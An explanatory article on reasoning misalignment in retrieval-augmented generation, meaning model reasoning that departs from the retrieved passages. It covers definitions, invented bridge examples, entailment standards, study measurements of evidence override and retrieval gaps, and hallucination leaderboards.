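# Reasoning misalignment in retrieval-augmented generation: when a model's reasoning drifts from its retrieved evidence

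## What does it mean for reasoning to be inconsistent with the retrieved evidence?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches documents, and a language model then answers a question with those documents in its input. The term dates from 2020. RAG is now a common way to connect language models to material that their training did not cover, such as a company's internal files or last week's news, and it lets users check answers against the documents. It does not guarantee that the answer comes from them. A model can receive passages that settle a question and still reason in a way those passages do not support, a failure called reasoning misalignment.

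### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator of a RAG system cuts a collection of documents into short passages, often called chunks. A program called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question (the query) comes in, the system turns it into a vector too and ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. It places the top *k* passages, where the operator chooses *k*, in the language model's input with the query, and the model writes an answer. For example, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, cut 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks and tried values of *k* from 4 to 200.

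Retrieved evidence is the passages that reach the model's input. The model can also draw on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever training has stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. For example, a model can write an adequate paragraph on the French Revolution with no documents in its input. A RAG answer mixes the two sources, and a reader often cannot tell which one supplied a given sentence.

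Many models write out intermediate steps before answering a question. These steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. They matter most for multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from two or more passages, because the trace should show how the model combined them.

Comparing a trace with its evidence also requires the concept of entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. "The ferry sank in March" entails "the ferry sank" but not "the ferry sank in bad weather", however likely bad weather is. Entailment depends only on how the text and the statement are related, so it can hold even when both are false.

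### The definition and its three phases

The name and the definition come from a 2025 paper by Wei, Zhou and colleagues, in *Retrieval is Not Enough*. They propose to treat RAG as "retrieval-augmented reasoning", on the ground that standard systems often fail to keep a model's reasoning consistent with what the retriever has found. Their definition involves a query *q*, a set of retrieved documents *D*, and the trace *y* that the model produces. If *y* consists of the steps *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, then *y* is misaligned when

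- *D* is relevant to *q*,
- *D* contains the facts needed to answer *q*, and
- there is at least one step *s*ᵢ that *D* does not entail.

The conditions on relevance and content limit the term to failures of reasoning. If the retriever returns the wrong passages, the term does not apply, whatever the model does next. The condition on steps is strict, since a single unsupported step is enough to make the reasoning inconsistent with the evidence. A step is unsupported if *D* contradicts it or contains nothing that bears on it, though these two cases differ in seriousness.

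Wei and colleagues divide the reasoning into three phases and argue that misalignment can arise in each "despite ideal retrieval". In relevance assessment, the model separates the passages relevant to the query from the rest. In query-evidence mapping, it links the information sought to the statements that provide it. In evidence-integrated synthesis, it combines those statements into a conclusion.

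An invented example makes the phases easier to tell apart. Neither of these bridges exists. Suppose that a user asks which of two bridges carried road traffic first, and that the retriever returns two passages:

> The Arlen Bridge opened to rail in 1931 and to road traffic in 1936.
>
> The Corrow Bridge opened to road traffic in 1934.

The passages are relevant and contain everything needed to answer the question. In a sound trace, the model takes the road date for each bridge, 1936 and 1934, notes that 1934 is earlier, and answers with the Corrow Bridge.

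In this trace, the model misjudges relevance: "The passage on the Corrow Bridge concerns a different crossing and does not help. The Arlen Bridge opened to road traffic in 1936. So the Arlen Bridge carried road traffic first." The date is correct, but the model discarded half of its evidence, so it could not compare the two bridges. Treating an irrelevant passage as relevant would be the opposite error in the same phase.

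A fault in mapping looks like this: "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931. The Corrow Bridge opened in 1934. So the Arlen Bridge carried road traffic first." The model has used both passages and compared the two years correctly, but 1931 is the year the trains started. It has matched a query about road traffic to the wrong half of the sentence. This is the error a hurried human reader would be most likely to make, since the first date in the passage is right next to the word "opened".

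In synthesis, a model can have all the facts it needs and still combine them incorrectly: "The Arlen Bridge opened to road traffic in 1936. The Corrow Bridge opened to road traffic in 1934. So the Arlen Bridge carried road traffic first." Both premises come from the retrieved passages, but the conclusion contradicts them.

All three traces end in the same wrong answer, and the entailment test alone is not enough to tell which phase failed. In the mapping trace, the passages do entail that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1931, so the first step to fail the test is the conclusion, as in the synthesis trace. Someone has to read the steps to see that one model picked the wrong date and the other got the comparison wrong. The phases are also not sharply separated. One could describe the rail date as a relevance error within a single sentence, and Wei and colleagues call the phases "interdependent".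 The division is less useful as a strict classification of errors. It is most useful for deciding what kind of correction a trace needs, which is how they use it in AlignRAG, their method for revising traces with a trained critic.

### The right answer for a wrong reason

Misaligned reasoning can still reach a correct answer. Here is another trace about the bridges: "The Arlen Bridge is a railway bridge and has never carried cars. The Corrow Bridge opened to road traffic in 1934. So the Corrow Bridge carried road traffic first." The answer is correct, but the first step contradicts the passage's statement that cars have used the Arlen Bridge since 1936.

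Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, call such cases "right-answer-wrong-reason" failures. They mention that, on multi-hop questions, a model may reach the expected answer while citing irrelevant documents, confusing one entity with another, or following an inconsistent chain of steps. This can easily happen with a yes-or-no question or a choice between two bridges, because a model that guesses will be right half the time.

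Scoring the final answer cannot reveal the fault, and neither can testing whether the passages entail that answer. They do entail it, because 1934 is earlier than 1936 regardless of what the model wrote about railways. The trace counts as inconsistent only because the definition applies to every step.

Inconsistent reasoning matters even when the answer is right, because the same reasoning can give a wrong answer when the evidence changes. Suppose someone corrects the first passage so that road traffic on the Arlen Bridge begins in 1932. The sound trace would now end with the Arlen Bridge, which is the correct answer. A model that keeps reasoning that the Arlen Bridge never carried cars would still answer "Corrow", which would now be wrong. The degree to which a model's reasoning and answer change when the evidence changes is its evidence sensitivity, and a correct answer on one set of passages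 reveals little about it. Anyone who relies on the trace to learn about the Arlen Bridge, or to decide whether to trust the answer, also comes away with a false belief.

### Four failures that are easily confused with it

A trace can contain unsupported steps because retrieval failed. Suppose the retriever had returned the passage on the Arlen Bridge together with a note on the Corrow Bridge's architect, and the model had written that the Corrow Bridge opened to road traffic in 1938. The evidence does not support that date, but it does not contain the right one either, so the model could not have found it by reading more carefully. The remedy is a better search, or a model that declines to answer. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a score based on answers alone conflates two problems: a retriever that does not find the right passages, and a reader (the language model) that does not use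 them. They therefore measure the availability of evidence separately from its use. For a multi-hop question, the evidence is available only if *D* contains all the facts that the answer needs. Calling a trace misaligned therefore requires first establishing which facts those are. This is straightforward on a benchmark where annotators have marked the necessary passages, but in a working system it requires a separate judgement.

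Misalignment is also different from falsehood. A model that reasons correctly from a wrong document will reach a wrong conclusion. If the Corrow Bridge in fact opened in 1937 and the passage has a misprint, the sound trace above is false about the world but still evidence-faithful, meaning that the retrieved evidence supports it. If a model instead ignores the misprint and supplies the true date from its parametric knowledge, its statement is true but the evidence does not support it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, separate support from truth with a simple test. A source *P* supports a statement *s* if a reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". They deliberately avoid judging whether *s* is true, and leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. The definition of misalignment does not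 settle whether a model should follow a passage that it has reason to think mistaken, which depends on what we want from the model.

A trace is text that the model writes, and Liu and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, caution that such written rationales may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Suppose a model has the Corrow Bridge's history in its weights, derives the answer from that, and then writes out a comparison of 1936 and 1934. The passages support every step of the trace, so it is perfectly aligned by the definition, although the passages may have played no part in the result. The model's computation could also use the right date while the written explanation misstates it.

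The abstract of *Retrieval is Not Enough* describes misalignment as a divergence between the evidence and the model's "internal reasoning trajectory", but the method Wei and colleagues propose examines only written text. A critic reads what the model wrote, and the model rewrites it. The method does not examine activity inside the network, so its findings, whether of misalignment or of none, are only about the text. It makes sense to read "internal" loosely, as referring to the steps before the final answer. If it refers to the computation itself, applying the definition would require a kind of evidence that the paper does not collect.

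Citations raise a narrower version of the same problem. A model may write its answer first and then cite a passage it did not use to reach that answer, which is called post-rationalization. The passage may still support the answer, and in that sense the citation is correct. Banerjee and colleagues, whose method requires models to cite the lines their answers rest on, warn that such citations do not guarantee faithful reasoning. Misalignment instead concerns whether the reasoning steps have support, so a trace can be misaligned with flawless citations or with none.

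### Where strict entailment rules out too much

In the examples so far, the two passages contained every fact needed for the trace, but this is rare with ordinary questions. Banerjee and colleagues use a test that places a single sentence somewhere in a very long stretch of book text. In one example, line 1,284 reads "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years," and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade.

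Brandade is a dish of salted cod. A reasonable trace would go: Stuart is vegan; Brandade contains fish; vegans do not eat fish; so Stuart cannot eat Brandade. The answer and every step are correct, but the book contains nothing about Brandade. Under strict entailment, the step about fish has no support in *D*, so the trace counts as misaligned.

Taken literally, the standard is even stricter. According to the text, Stuart *mentioned* that he has been vegan for years, and people sometimes mention things that are untrue, so even "Stuart is vegan" does not strictly follow. Almost no reasoning trace about ordinary prose would pass this test.

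The strict reading also conflicts with the definition's own condition that *D* contain the facts needed to answer. If the documents must state the fact about Brandade, then *D* is insufficient and the definition doesn't cover the case. No trace about Stuart could then count as misaligned, even one that named a character whom the text shows eating cod. If *D* is sufficient because any competent reader can supply the missing fact, then the model must be free to supply it too. The same background knowledge has to be allowed in judging the steps as in judging the documents.

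Banerjee and colleagues call the line about Stuart "anchor evidence". It provides the fact about the particular person, while the model's parametric knowledge completes the inference. They state that in this setting, a correct answer with a correct citation does not establish a complete chain of evidence within the text. For a cleaner test, they also built a version in which a second inserted sentence describes Brandade as a fish-based dish made with salted cod, so the model has to find and combine two lines. In their citation experiments, they instruct the model to use only information from the context and to reply "NA" if the context does not settle the question. This instruction is slightly at odds with the single-sentence version, because a model that followed it literally would reply "NA" to the question about Brandade and be marked wrong.

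Older research had already adopted a looser definition of entailment. In a series of public competitions that began in 2005, entrants built programs to recognise when one text entails another. The organisers counted a text as entailing a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true, as Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues explain in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, their overview of the 2011 round. Background knowledge was allowed, but the statement had to follow from the text and the knowledge together, not from the knowledge alone.

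This rule correctly allows the answer about Stuart. General knowledge about cod and vegans doesn't include anything about him, so the model needs the text to answer. The rule still excludes an answer that a model could have given without reading the text.

The rule works less well for individual steps. Knowledge alone establishes that "Brandade contains fish", so under the restriction the text does not entail it. The rule would therefore reject the step it was meant to allow if it were applied to every step of a trace. It should apply only to the answer, and the steps need to be handled differently.

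### Where it lets too much through

Strict entailment also has a gap in the other direction, which is easier to overlook, because it can accept faulty reasoning. For example, a trace about the bridges might read: "The Arlen Bridge opened to rail in 1931. The Corrow Bridge opened to road traffic in 1934. So the Corrow Bridge carried road traffic first." The passages entail each of the three sentences, so the trace satisfies the definition. But the conclusion does not follow from the first two sentences, because the trace never mentions when the Arlen Bridge opened to road traffic, which the comparison requires.

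The definition covers whether the evidence supports each statement, but not whether a reasoning step follows from the steps before it. Checking that requires comparing the step with those earlier steps as well as with the documents.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 reasoning chains in which human annotators labelled each step. They first decided whether the step was relevant to the question. Irrelevant steps do not invalidate a chain, and they were rare in this dataset, where 98.6% of steps were relevant. The annotators then decided what type of step it was. An attribution step introduces a fact that needs checking against an external source, while a logical step draws an inference from earlier steps. Some steps do both.

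Annotators then check the two kinds of step separately. For an attribution step, they record whether the source fully supports it, partly supports it, contradicts it, or neither supports nor contradicts it. For a logical step, they assume that all the outside facts in the chain are correct and judge only whether the inference holds. One example gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is marked correct because it follows from the two figures. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction when they check a trace, with one item for whether the cited documents support individual claims and another for the step from the reasoning to the answer.

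In the trace about Brandade, the steps about Stuart and the dish are attribution steps, and the conclusion is a logical step. All of them pass under this scheme, provided that the source for the dish can be something other than the book. In REVEAL it could be, because Jacovi and colleagues checked the steps against Wikipedia paragraphs that they had retrieved separately for each step. This differs from the RAG setting, where *D* is fixed and the aim is to find out whether the model has kept to it.

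### A workable definition

A step in a trace is acceptable if it meets one of three tests: the retrieved passages support it, meaning a reader would accept "according to these passages" in front of it; it follows from earlier acceptable steps; or it states correct general background knowledge that the passages do not contradict. The answer must also depend on the passages, so that background knowledge alone would not have produced it. A trace is misaligned when the passages are sufficient by this same standard and a step that matters to the answer meets none of the tests, or when the answer does not depend on the passages at all.

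The trace about Stuart passes under this definition, and so does the sound trace about the bridges, including its unstated premise that 1934 comes before 1936. The claim that the Arlen Bridge has never carried cars fails because it contradicts a passage, which background knowledge cannot excuse. The trace that skipped the Arlen Bridge's road date also fails, because its inference is faulty.

Not everyone will like the proviso about contradiction, because it can make a model's reasoning misaligned even when its conclusion is right. In a further version of their test, Banerjee and colleagues inserted the statement that falafel contains minced lamb. A model that reasons from the ordinary recipe and concludes that a vegan can eat falafel is right about falafel as most people know it, but it is misaligned because it has replaced the evidence with its own knowledge.

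The phrase "general background knowledge" remains vague. It clearly covers the fact that cod is a fish and clearly excludes the year in which a particular bridge opened to cars, but many cases fall in between. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but to accept the statement a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues note that such knowledge varies from person to person. Their test allows for this variation because it relies on a generic reader who accepts the "according to" sentence "with a chosen level of confidence".

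A strict reading of "unsupported" can group sensible reasoning steps with fabrications. Jacovi and colleagues examined a sample of 40 steps that annotators of the REVEAL dataset had marked as unsupported. Nineteen were false. Of the 21 that were true, 13 had relevant evidence but were marked as unsupported because connecting them to it took further reasoning and knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga or what the letters ACM stand for. The sample is small, and the models that produced the steps are old and wrote their reasoning chains without seeing the evidence paragraphs, so these numbers don't show how often RAG systems go wrong today.

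Trained annotators also disagreed about how to label reasoning steps. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logical ones. Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18% of chains that contained a step on which no three of the five annotators could agree, then examined 199 disputed attribution steps from that group. The most common source of disagreement, present in about a quarter of those steps, was how much world knowledge a reader may bring to the text. A count of misaligned traces therefore depends partly on how much background knowledge the person or program doing the counting allows, and two studies that differ on this can report different rates for the same model.

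## How often does it happen, and is retrieval or reading the weaker link?

Several studies have measured how often models depart from their evidence, but what they count is only related to misalignment. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether retrieval or reading is the weaker link. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, found that retrieval seldom failed, but models often answered from parametric knowledge even when they had relevant passages. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the main weakness to the retriever, which usually found some of the facts a question needed but rarely all of them. The studies' designs differ enough that both results can be right.

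### Evidence present but overridden

Elchafei and colleagues used 1,500 medical questions drawn from clinical guidelines and similar texts, and 3,000 multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles from HotpotQA. They split every question into facets, the smallest sub-questions someone would have to answer along the way. This gave 11,007 medical facets and 24,039 HotpotQA facets, or seven to eight per question. A retriever then fetched the five closest passages for each facet.

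Three older and fairly small models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then answered each facet under three conditions. In the first, the model could use only the passages and had to reply "NO_ANSWER" if they did not clearly support an answer. In the second, it could also use its own knowledge. In the third, it had no passages. A facet counts as failed evidence if the retriever found nothing relevant and the passages-only attempt gave no answer. It counts as overridden if the retriever found relevant passages and the passages-only attempt failed, but an attempt that allowed the model's own knowledge succeeded.

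Averaged over the three models, 28.4% of medical facets were overridden and 7.0% had failed evidence. Another 7.5% had passages on the right topic that contradicted the model's answer or did not support it. In 38.1%, the model was wrong without the passages and right with them, and in 19.0% it was right under every condition. On HotpotQA, the override rate was 42.3% and the failure rate was 5.8%. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how models use evidence, not whether the retriever finds it.

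The results for individual models weaken that conclusion. All three models received the same passages for the same facets, so a label that measured only retrieval would give each model the same failure rate. But the rate on medical facets ranges from 0.1% for Llama to 20.6% for Gemini. Gemini also has by far the lowest override rate, at 12.5% against 38.2% for Llama. The labels must therefore partly reflect how each model behaved.

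The override label used by Elchafei and colleagues can include cases where the retrieved evidence is insufficient. In one example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. One of its facets is "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?" The closest passage had a similarity score of 0.77, which they describe as strong retrieval, though a high score shows that a passage is about the right subject, not that it contains the answer. With the passages alone, the model followed its instructions and replied "NO_ANSWER". When it could use its own knowledge, it correctly answered that Vessels won in 1952. The facet counts as overridden, but the explanation given for the label is that the retrieved evidence was "insufficient to fully support" the answer. This is not misalignment as Wei and colleagues define it, because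 their definition requires sufficient evidence.

The override label requires an attempt with parametric knowledge to succeed, so the override rate is not an error rate. Allowing that knowledge also generally improved the final answers. On the harder medical questions, Gemini's F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1, was 0.18 with passages only, 0.36 with passages and its own knowledge, and 0.34 with no passages. Elchafei and colleagues also checked whether the passages entailed the overridden answers, and found that the passages strongly supported some and contradicted others. The 28.4% rate therefore includes cases where a model went against its evidence, filled a gap in it, or gave an answer the passages supported.

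### Some of the facts, or all of them

Banerjee and colleagues tested the retriever separately from the language model. They used 2,255 questions about news articles, each with a list of the two to four facts needed to answer it. When the retriever returned ten chunks (*k* = 10), it found at least one of these facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. For questions that the benchmark labels "inference", it found all of them for 8%. Even with 100 chunks, it found every fact for only 71% of all 2,255 questions.

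Simple probability predicts a gap of roughly this size. In a sample of 50 of these questions, ten chunks contained about half of the facts needed. If each fact independently had a 50% chance of being retrieved, a question that needs two facts would have a 75% chance of getting at least one and a 25% chance of getting both. For three facts, the chances would be 88% and 13%. A retriever can therefore score well on the usual measure, which is whether it found anything relevant, and still miss some of the evidence for most multi-hop questions.

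Banerjee and colleagues then gave the questions to language models under two conditions. In the RAG condition, the retriever searched all 609 articles. In the comparison condition there was no retriever, and the model received every article that contained a needed fact, together with 20 others, in an input of about 241,000 characters. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer. The joint score also required the model to cite every line that contained a needed fact, so citing one of two lines earned nothing. These are the results in percent, with the joint score for the comparison condition only:

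| Model | Questions | Correct, *k* = 10 | Correct, *k* = 200 | Correct, needed articles supplied | Joint score, needed articles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 60 | 76 | 86 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 48 | 74 | 82 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 44 | 66 | 78 | 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 52.5 | 74 | 88.5 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 41.5 | 52 | 54 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 48.2 | 5.5 |

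With ten chunks, the first three models scored 26 to 34 percentage points lower than they did with the needed articles supplied. With a sample of only 50, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The gap is still too large to be chance alone, and the other three models, tested on a larger sample, also show a gap of 13 to 36 points.

The comparison is also uneven because the retriever had to find the right articles among 609, while the long-input condition supplied them with only 20 distractors. The gap therefore measures how much performance drops when the system has to search a large collection. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge the unevenness and warn against treating the gap as a general advantage of long inputs over RAG.

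They also ran a fairer test that used the same 11 research papers in both conditions. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. On the 38 questions that the papers could answer, all five models scored higher when they read the papers in full than when they used the best version of retrieval. The difference was 0.05 for GPT-5, 0.08 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.12 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.13 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This advantage is much smaller than in the earlier test, and for GPT-5 it equals about two of the 38 questions.

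Some of the retrieval problem comes from the plain similarity search behind most of these results, and can be reduced without changing the model that reads the passages. When Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its passages before indexing them, the share of questions with all the evidence in ten retrieved passages rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. Four of the five models they retested scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on the judge's scale. In a separate test with two facts hidden in a million characters of book text, the system had to retrieve 920 passages to be sure of including both. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the passages by relevance, cut this to 149.

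### How both results can hold

The two studies could attribute the same event to different components, the retriever or the model. In the earlier example, the retriever finds the passage on the Arlen Bridge but only a note about the Corrow Bridge's architect. If the model then supplies the right year, 1934, from parametric knowledge and answers correctly, Banerjee and colleagues would still count a retrieval failure, because one of the two facts was never retrieved. Elchafei and colleagues could easily count the facet "When did the Corrow Bridge open to road traffic?" as an override by the model, because the note is about the right bridge but doesn't contain the answer, which the model supplies from memory.

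The two studies also search differently. Banerjee and colleagues search once for the whole question, so a single query has to match several facts in different articles. Elchafei and colleagues search separately for each facet, which removes most of that difficulty. On HotpotQA they also wrote the facets from the sentences annotators had marked as the solution, so a facet can contain information that a working system would have to find first. For example, a user asking about the nationality of a film's director doesn't name the director, but the facet "What is Larry Charles's nationality?" does. The facet about Billy Vessels reveals the answer to the whole question. Retrieval fails so rarely in Elchafei and colleagues' study partly because the queries are much easier than the ones users write.

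Banerjee and colleagues' title, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, in turn understates the models' reading failures. With every needed article supplied, GPT-5 still answered 14% of the questions incorrectly, Sonnet 4.5 18% and Gemini 3 Flash 22%. These may be the closest figures in either study to a failure rate with sufficient evidence. They are still rough, because matching against a reference string can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, and because the model had to find a few sentences in an input as long as a short book, which is much longer than a typical RAG prompt.

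The joint scores are far lower, but they are harder to interpret. A model may use a line without citing it, or cite a different line that contains the same fact, since news articles often repeat one another. Banerjee and colleagues accept that real questions may have more than one valid set of evidence. Correct answers don't prove that a model used its evidence either. In the sample of 50, ten chunks contained all the needed facts for 28% of the questions, yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly. It therefore answered at least 32% of the questions correctly without the complete list of facts, whether from memory, by a lucky guess, or because another passage contained the same information.

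When a multi-hop question gets a single plain search, retrieval is the weaker link, because for most such questions the search misses some of the needed evidence. Models still make reading errors when the evidence is complete, and the number of errors depends heavily on the model. Neither study measures how often reasoning traces are misaligned, since one scores answers to sub-questions and the other scores final answers and citations.

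### When a passage contradicts what the model knows

One of Banerjee and colleagues' tests comes closer to isolating the reader, because the evidence is always in the input. This book-text test inserts two sentences, one about a character's diet and one about a food or drink. They compare a true version of the second sentence with a false one, such as a description of falafel that contains minced lamb or black coffee made with whole milk. A model that follows its instructions should accept the false description.

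Averaged across models, answer accuracy fell from 76.2% with the true sentence to 69.2% with the false one. The joint score, which requires the model to cite both sentences as well, fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. The results for individual models vary widely:

- Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that lost no answer accuracy. GPT-5 also stayed fairly stable, although the joint score fell for both.
- GLM-5.2 fell from 79% to 72% on answers and from 73% to 70% on the joint score.
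- Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points of answer accuracy, and Sonnet 4 about 12.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 12 points on answers and 10 on the joint score.
- GPT-4.1 had the largest drop in the joint score, about 13 points, and o3-mini lost about 9.
- GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8% on answers and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from 12% to 5%, but both had already done badly with the true sentence.

In Banerjee and colleagues' averages, the gap between answer accuracy and the joint score was 26.3 points with the true sentence and 25.2 with the false one. They nevertheless report that contradiction widens the gap, and take this as a sign that models reach the expected answer without using the text properly. The joint score did fall slightly more in proportion to its starting level, by 12% against 9% for answer accuracy. It is safer to conclude that contradiction reduces both, and that models often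 failed to cite both sentences even when nothing contradicted their knowledge.

A fall of seven points is also smaller than one would expect if models routinely relied on memory over the text. But the test may make them look more faithful to the text than they are. Asking which character cannot eat falafel implies that somebody can't, and the inserted sentence may be the only mention of anyone's diet. A model that ignores what the text says about lamb could therefore still name the vegan by elimination.

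### Do reasoning models stray more?

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer. A longer trace might help them read more carefully, but it also adds steps that can go wrong. Two leaderboards from the same company seem to give conflicting evidence about which effect is stronger.

In November 2025 Vectara, which sells RAG software, launched a harder version of its public hallucination leaderboard. Models summarize more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, checks each summary against its article, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries it flags. Gemini 3 Pro, a newly released reasoning model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which Vectara also describes as thinking models, all exceeded 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had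 the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

The other leaderboard uses FaithJudge, an LLM judge that is given human-annotated responses to a source before it grades a new response. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) present it in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Among the models they list, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can both reason before they answer, had the lowest rates, at 6.3% and 6.7%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 came next at 9.8%. The reasoning model o3-mini was in the middle at 12.5%, slightly worse than GPT-4.1 at 11.9%. GPT-4o was at 15.9%, Llama 3.3 70B at 16.4% and Qwen2.5 72B at 20.7%.

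The two lists contradict each other less than they appear to, because they compare different models on different tasks. Reasoning models rank well on the FaithJudge list partly because the other models on it are mostly from 2024 and early 2025. The newer leaderboard includes more recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2. FaithJudge covers summarization, question answering and turning structured data into text, while the newer leaderboard covers only summarization, often of long and technical articles.

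Vectara's instructions for those summaries also include "Do not infer". A model that draws a correct conclusion from an article breaks this rule, and HHEM may flag the result. The rule is reasonable for summaries, but many RAG questions can't be answered without inference. A high rate on this leaderboard may therefore partly reflect a tendency to draw inferences, which is useful for those questions.

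The choice of detector matters too. On a difficult set of human-labelled summaries, Tamber and colleagues found that an open version of HHEM reached 52.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and FaithJudge reached 84.0%. The newer leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, so this result does not apply to it directly. Vectara also has a commercial interest in high rates for famous models, because they help sell HHEM and a correction product, which its announcement recommends to readers who want fewer hallucinations. That does not make the rates wrong, but outsiders cannot repeat the test because the articles are not public.

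Neither leaderboard can show whether reasoning itself is the cause, because the models on them also differ in size, training and age. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks what a model writes against a fully specified reference world, provides a better test by running the same model with extended reasoning on and off. When a model could find the answer by reading its context carefully, reasoning reduced the hallucination rate from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it had to work out what would happen next, reasoning increased the rate from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. *HalluWorld* hypothesizes that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to invent plausible intermediate states instead of relying on what it has observed.

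This is the most informative of the comparisons, though it covers only two models from one company and does not use retrieved documents. If the pattern holds for RAG, reasoning should help with questions that the passages answer directly, but it could hurt when the model has to go beyond them. The four-to-five-point increase on the harder questions is larger than the decrease on the easier ones, so the overall effect would depend on what users ask.

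Small reasoning models seem to do worse. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tested them on five question-answering datasets, including HotpotQA, with the evidence for each answer included in the context, which is close to the setting in the definition of misalignment. The models tended to have more severe problems with unsupported content, especially in the reasoning trace rather than the answer, so some correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning. Leaderboards that grade only the finished text would miss these cases.

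How a reasoning model is trained may affect hallucination more than whether it reasons. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also an open debate about those trained with a complete pipeline. In research it cites, models trained on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning hallucinated less, while models that received only one of the two hallucinated more. The survey covers hallucination in general, including on questions with no documents, so its evidence about RAG is indirect.

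Newer models have since replaced all the models in these results. The leaderboard rates above date from 2025, and the newest models Banerjee and colleagues tested are GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. There seem to be no public measurements of how closely the leading models released in the second half of 2026 follow supplied evidence in their reasoning.

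## Why does a model reason past a passage that holds the answer?

When a model's input contains the answer and the model still gets it wrong, the cause lies in how the model handles that input. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Knowledge stored in the model's parameters may override the text, the model may weigh passages by superficial features such as repetition, evidence may not travel far enough through the network, or the input may be too long. Several of these could contribute to one wrong answer.

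### When parametric knowledge wins

If a passage gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland and the model answers "Warsaw", the answer could have come from the passage or from the model's weights. To tell which, experimenters replace "Warsaw" with "London" in the passage. The two sources then lead to different answers, so the model's answer shows which one it followed.

But the altered passage is usually false, so a model that rejects it may be doing the right thing. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore separated two cases, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. When the passage was wrong and the model's own answer was right, the six models kept their answer 21% to 59% of the time. When the passage was right and the model's own answer was wrong, they kept their answer only 4% to 7% of the time. In another 6% to 17% of those cases, the final answer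 matched neither the passage nor the model's original answer, and for five of the six models this was more common than keeping the wrong answer.

Models seem to check whether a passage is plausible. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the true passage, which had that figure. It also accepted an altered passage that gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300. True figures are usually plausible, which may be why models seldom rejected them. A model is also likely to be less sure of its remembered answer when that answer is wrong.

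A model is less likely to adopt a passage's answer when it is more confident in the answer it remembers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave its remembered answer. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the model became about 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the passage's answer, depending on the subject.

Models are also more likely to answer from memory when a fact is common in their training data. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave small open models nearly 63,000 prompts that paired a country with the wrong capital. The training data of one model family, Pythia, is public, so they could count how often each country appeared in it. The models answered from memory more often for countries that appeared more often. Elchafei and colleagues found more overrides on Wikipedia questions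 than on medical ones and offer a similar explanation, though those datasets differ in other ways too.

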